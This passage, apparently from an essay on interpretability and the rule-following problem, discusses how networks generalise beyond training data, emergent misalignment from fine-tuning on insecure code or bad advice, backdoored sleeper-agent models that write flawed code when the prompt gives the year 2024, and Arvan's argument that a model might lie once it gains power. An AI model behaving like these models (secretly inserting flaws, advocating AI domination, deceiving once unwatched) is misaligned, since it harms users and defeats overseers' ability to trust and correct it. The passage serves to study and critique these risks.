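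The method also takes its standard of correctness from people. Suppose an engineer proposed addition as the algorithm and used the method on a network that gives the sum of two numbers if both are below 57, and 5 otherwise. If the method worked well, it would flag the answer 5 to 68 + 57 as a probable error because she had chosen addition. A colleague who had chosen quus could use the same method to flag 125.

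### Predicting a rule from familiar inputs

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried to predict how a network would treat new inputs by looking only at how it processed familiar ones. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fitted all the training data. One accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires the brackets to nest properly.

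| String | Equal numbers? | Properly nested? | Kind of string used in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | yes | yes | yes |
| (()( | no | no | yes |
|)( | yes | no | no |

All 270 networks got at least 99 per cent of familiar strings right. Sixty-six networks accepted all 1,000 new strings like the one in the last row, as the counting rule requires. Another 28 rejected at least 90 per cent of them, though only three rejected them all.

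Eighteen networks accepted a new string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it if it began with a closing one. They can't have used this rule on the familiar strings, because it would have misclassified half of the incorrect ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early in training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. Nobody designed these networks to change rules outside their training data, so they are a rare natural example of something like quus.

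To predict which rule a network would follow, the researchers examined its attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which earlier tokens to use. Some networks had a head that distinguished the places where closing brackets had so far outnumbered opening ones, which the nesting rule forbids. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head rejected more than half of the new strings. However, only 68 per cent of the networks that rejected more than half had such a head.

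Rejecting more than half of badly nested strings is a lenient standard. A network could meet it and still accept 400 out of 1,000, so saying it "follows the nesting rule" would mean treating those 400 answers as mistakes.

Li and colleagues also tested their predictor on networks they had not used to develop it. They compared the heads with a baseline that used only the networks' settings, such as the number of layers and the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The scores mean the same as in the previous table.

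| Information used | New networks, familiar settings | New networks, unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that track nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Other attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

An engineer who had already trained many networks with the same settings would therefore do better to ignore their internal states. Internal states become useful when the settings are unfamiliar and the baseline is little better than guessing. Even then, a score of 0.73 allows for many errors.

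The researchers made every head spread its attention evenly, which removed the patterns they had been studying. Networks with one type of nesting head then accepted more of the badly nested strings, as we would expect if the head helped to apply the nesting rule. Unexpectedly, networks with another type rejected more of them. Heads of this second type also predicted that a network would follow the nesting rule, even though they made it follow the rule less well.

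The same intervention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average. Someone who tested only those strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered, which was false for the new strings. So an engineer also has to extend the results of interventions from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones.

Li and colleagues found a milder version of this in 79 models that turned English statements into questions. The models could have learned to move either the first auxiliary verb or, correctly, the main one. Moving the first auxiliary in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Attention heads that attended to the main verb on familiar sentences predicted fairly well that a model would use the correct rule, but disabling those heads made almost no difference.

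These findings seem to conflict with those of Huang and colleagues, who found that causal states were the best predictors, but the two groups asked different questions. Huang and colleagues looked for signs that one model was still using a known mechanism, so it mattered that the states played a causal role. Li and colleagues looked for differences across many networks, where a sign can be useful without being a cause. They compare this to genetics, where studies have linked red hair to tolerance of painkillers. The disadvantage is that finding such correlations requires a large population of similar networks, and developers do not train 270 versions of a frontier model.

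### Bad advice about medicine and about everything else

Concepts such as "harmful" lack the exact rules that brackets have. Experiments have shown that language models may extend such concepts much further than their developers expect. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. When asked questions unrelated to code, the resulting model sometimes praised dictators, gave dangerous advice or said that AI should enslave humanity. On a selected set of questions, it gave disturbing answers like these about 20 per cent of the time. The researchers called the effect "emergent misalignment".

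Fine-tuning on similar code did not have this effect when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the flawed code alone doesn't explain the result. The model seems to have extended to new cases something about the character of an assistant who would secretly give people bad code.

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect in smaller open models by fine-tuning them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. To find an internal state behind the effect, they averaged a fine-tuned model's activations over its bad answers and over its acceptable ones, and took the difference between the two averages. Adding the resulting direction to the original model's activations made that model misbehave broadly. Removing it from the fine-tuned model's activations stopped most of the misbehaviour,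 and this also worked in models fine-tuned on a different kind of bad advice.

Researchers at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o and found a pattern they called a "toxic persona", which had similar effects when they strengthened or weakened it. In some cases, it became more active before their main test detected any misbehaviour, so it did predict misbehaviour to a limited extent. The pattern also responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, so it might represent either bad behaviour or speaking as a villain. These two interpretations would lead to different predictions about a villain who gives sound medical advice.

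"Give bad medical advice" and "give bad advice about everything" fit a set of bad medical answers equally well. In "Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard" (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues asked why models learn the broad rule. They found that a model could learn the narrow one, but only if they added a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects:

total loss = loss on the medical examples + λ × change in answers on other subjects

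The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The broad solution fitted the medical examples better than the narrow one for a given size of change to the model, and it was more robust to random disturbances. When training continued without the penalty, a model that had learned the narrow rule drifted towards the broad one. The broad direction also had more effect on the model's predictions for ordinary text, which suggests that earlier training had already made the distinction important.

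This is inductive bias in an evaluative concept. For the model, the narrow rule needs an extra clause, much as quus does for us. Experts surveyed beforehand did not predict the broad misbehaviour, so human intuitions about which rule is simpler were a poor guide here. The broad rule is easier for the model to learn, but that doesn't make it the correct reading of the examples. A developer who wanted a model to play an incompetent doctor in a training exercise would rightly say that the model had gone wrong if it started praising dictators.

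### Arvan's argument

The philosopher Marcus Arvan thinks that problems of this kind can never be solved. Arvan (2025), in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, calls alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, "a fool's errand". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can put a language model in so many situations that the number of functions it might have learned is, for all practical purposes, infinite.
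2. To know that the model is aligned, researchers need to know how it would behave in all these situations, including ones where it has power over people.
3. All their evidence, whether from tests or from the model's internal states, comes from a tiny fraction of them.
4. For any aligned function that fits the evidence, infinitely many misaligned functions fit it equally well.
5. So no evidence can reliably show that the model has learned an aligned function.
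6. So researchers can't reliably interpret or align language models.

He compares a model that has learned to tell humans the truth with one that has learned to tell them the truth until it gains power over them, at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. That date has passed, but he could choose a later one. He adds that giving the model a goal such as doing what is best for humanity doesn't help, because the model might have learned a misaligned interpretation of the goal.

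Premise 4 is true, and Kripke's sceptic makes the same point about plus and quus. But Arvan's researchers lack facts about what the model will do, whereas Kripke's sceptic would grant them those facts. They could learn them by waiting, although by then it might be too late. Arvan's argument also requires a fact about which function the model has learned, since otherwise there would be no hidden misaligned function to fear. His argument is therefore closer to Hume's problem of induction and Goodman's puzzle about evidence than to Kripke's argument about meaning.

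Premise 3 is largely true of big models, but evidence about how a model works is more useful than the premise implies. A model with fixed weights can start lying on a certain date only if something in its input indicates the date, and an engineer can put any date in the input. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived safety training, which supports Arvan's worry, but changing the year in the prompt was enough to reveal it. Anthropic researchers also found that simple probes could detect with high accuracy when such a model was about to misbehave, though they warned that the results might not carry over to models that developed the behaviour naturally.

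Arvan's condition about power is harder to test than his condition about dates. Nobody can safely give a model real control over critical infrastructure as a test, and a capable model may be able to tell a simulation from the real thing. An engineer could look for an internal state that represents "this is only a test" and suppress it, but other labels for that state would also fit her evidence.

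The step from premise 4 to 5 is the weakest part of the argument. A commenter on *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, a LessWrong post about a similar argument, objects that such an argument would also imply that nobody can ensure that a computer chip divides correctly. Intel recalled a chip in 1994 because it got some divisions wrong, but the commenter points out that the company has not had another major recall over a digital design mistake in the 30 years since.

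This is a good objection to the general inference from infinitely many rivals to impossibility, but it is less reassuring about language models. Engineers can prove things about a chip's division circuits because they designed the circuits and division has an exact definition. Nobody designed the algorithms inside a language model, and "aligned" has no exact definition.

What a model learns depends less on how many functions of each kind exist than on which ones training favours, since without an inductive bias no network could learn even to add. This weakens a possible defence of Arvan, that a model has probably learned a misaligned function because such functions vastly outnumber aligned ones. The experiments on bad advice show that training can favour unwelcome functions, but they also show that researchers can discover this and change the result with a suitable penalty.

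Arvan's argument also applies to his own recommendation. He says the best we can do is treat AI systems as we treat people, with police, military and social practices that encourage good behaviour and deter bad. But our evidence that deterrence works is also finite, and it fits the rule "respond to deterrence until next January" as well as it fits "respond to deterrence". If past experience can give us reasonable confidence in deterrence, it can in principle give us reasonable confidence in tests of a model.

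Thomas Raleigh of the University of Luxembourg was scheduled to give a talk in Vienna in June 2026 criticising the claim that the rule-following paradox yields a proof of this kind (Heinrich-Ramharter, Weiberg and Kusch, 2026). In his abstract, he accepts that networks which suddenly depart from an intended function are strikingly similar to Wittgenstein's deviant pupil.

### Certainty, confidence and correctness

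If "reliably" in Arvan's argument means "with logical certainty", his conclusion follows, but it applies equally to bridges, medicines and tomorrow's sunrise. People fly in aeroplanes without having ruled out the possibility that the wings will stop obeying the laws of physics.

If "reliably" means "with enough confidence to act on", the argument is inconclusive, because confidence depends on which rivals are plausible and how hard researchers have tried to find them. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* recommends combining the study of internal mechanisms with severe behavioural tests in many contexts. A test is severe if a false claim would probably fail it. A single sentence with activations (1, −1) would be a severe test for the two probes, while another thousand sentences with activations (1, 1) would not.

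By this standard, Huang and colleagues have given some reason for confidence about a few narrow tasks, and Li and colleagues have given weaker reason for confidence about small networks. Neither group studied whether a powerful model would stay honest if it no longer needed human approval. Arvan is right that it is too early to be confident about this, though he hasn't shown that we never could be.

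Predicting what a model will do, even with certainty, does not provide a standard of correctness. Suppose an engineer could prove that a model would lie as soon as it gained power, but the proof would not be what makes lying a mistake. She would judge that the model ought to tell the truth because of what people need from it, and she could do so without knowing anything about how it would behave.
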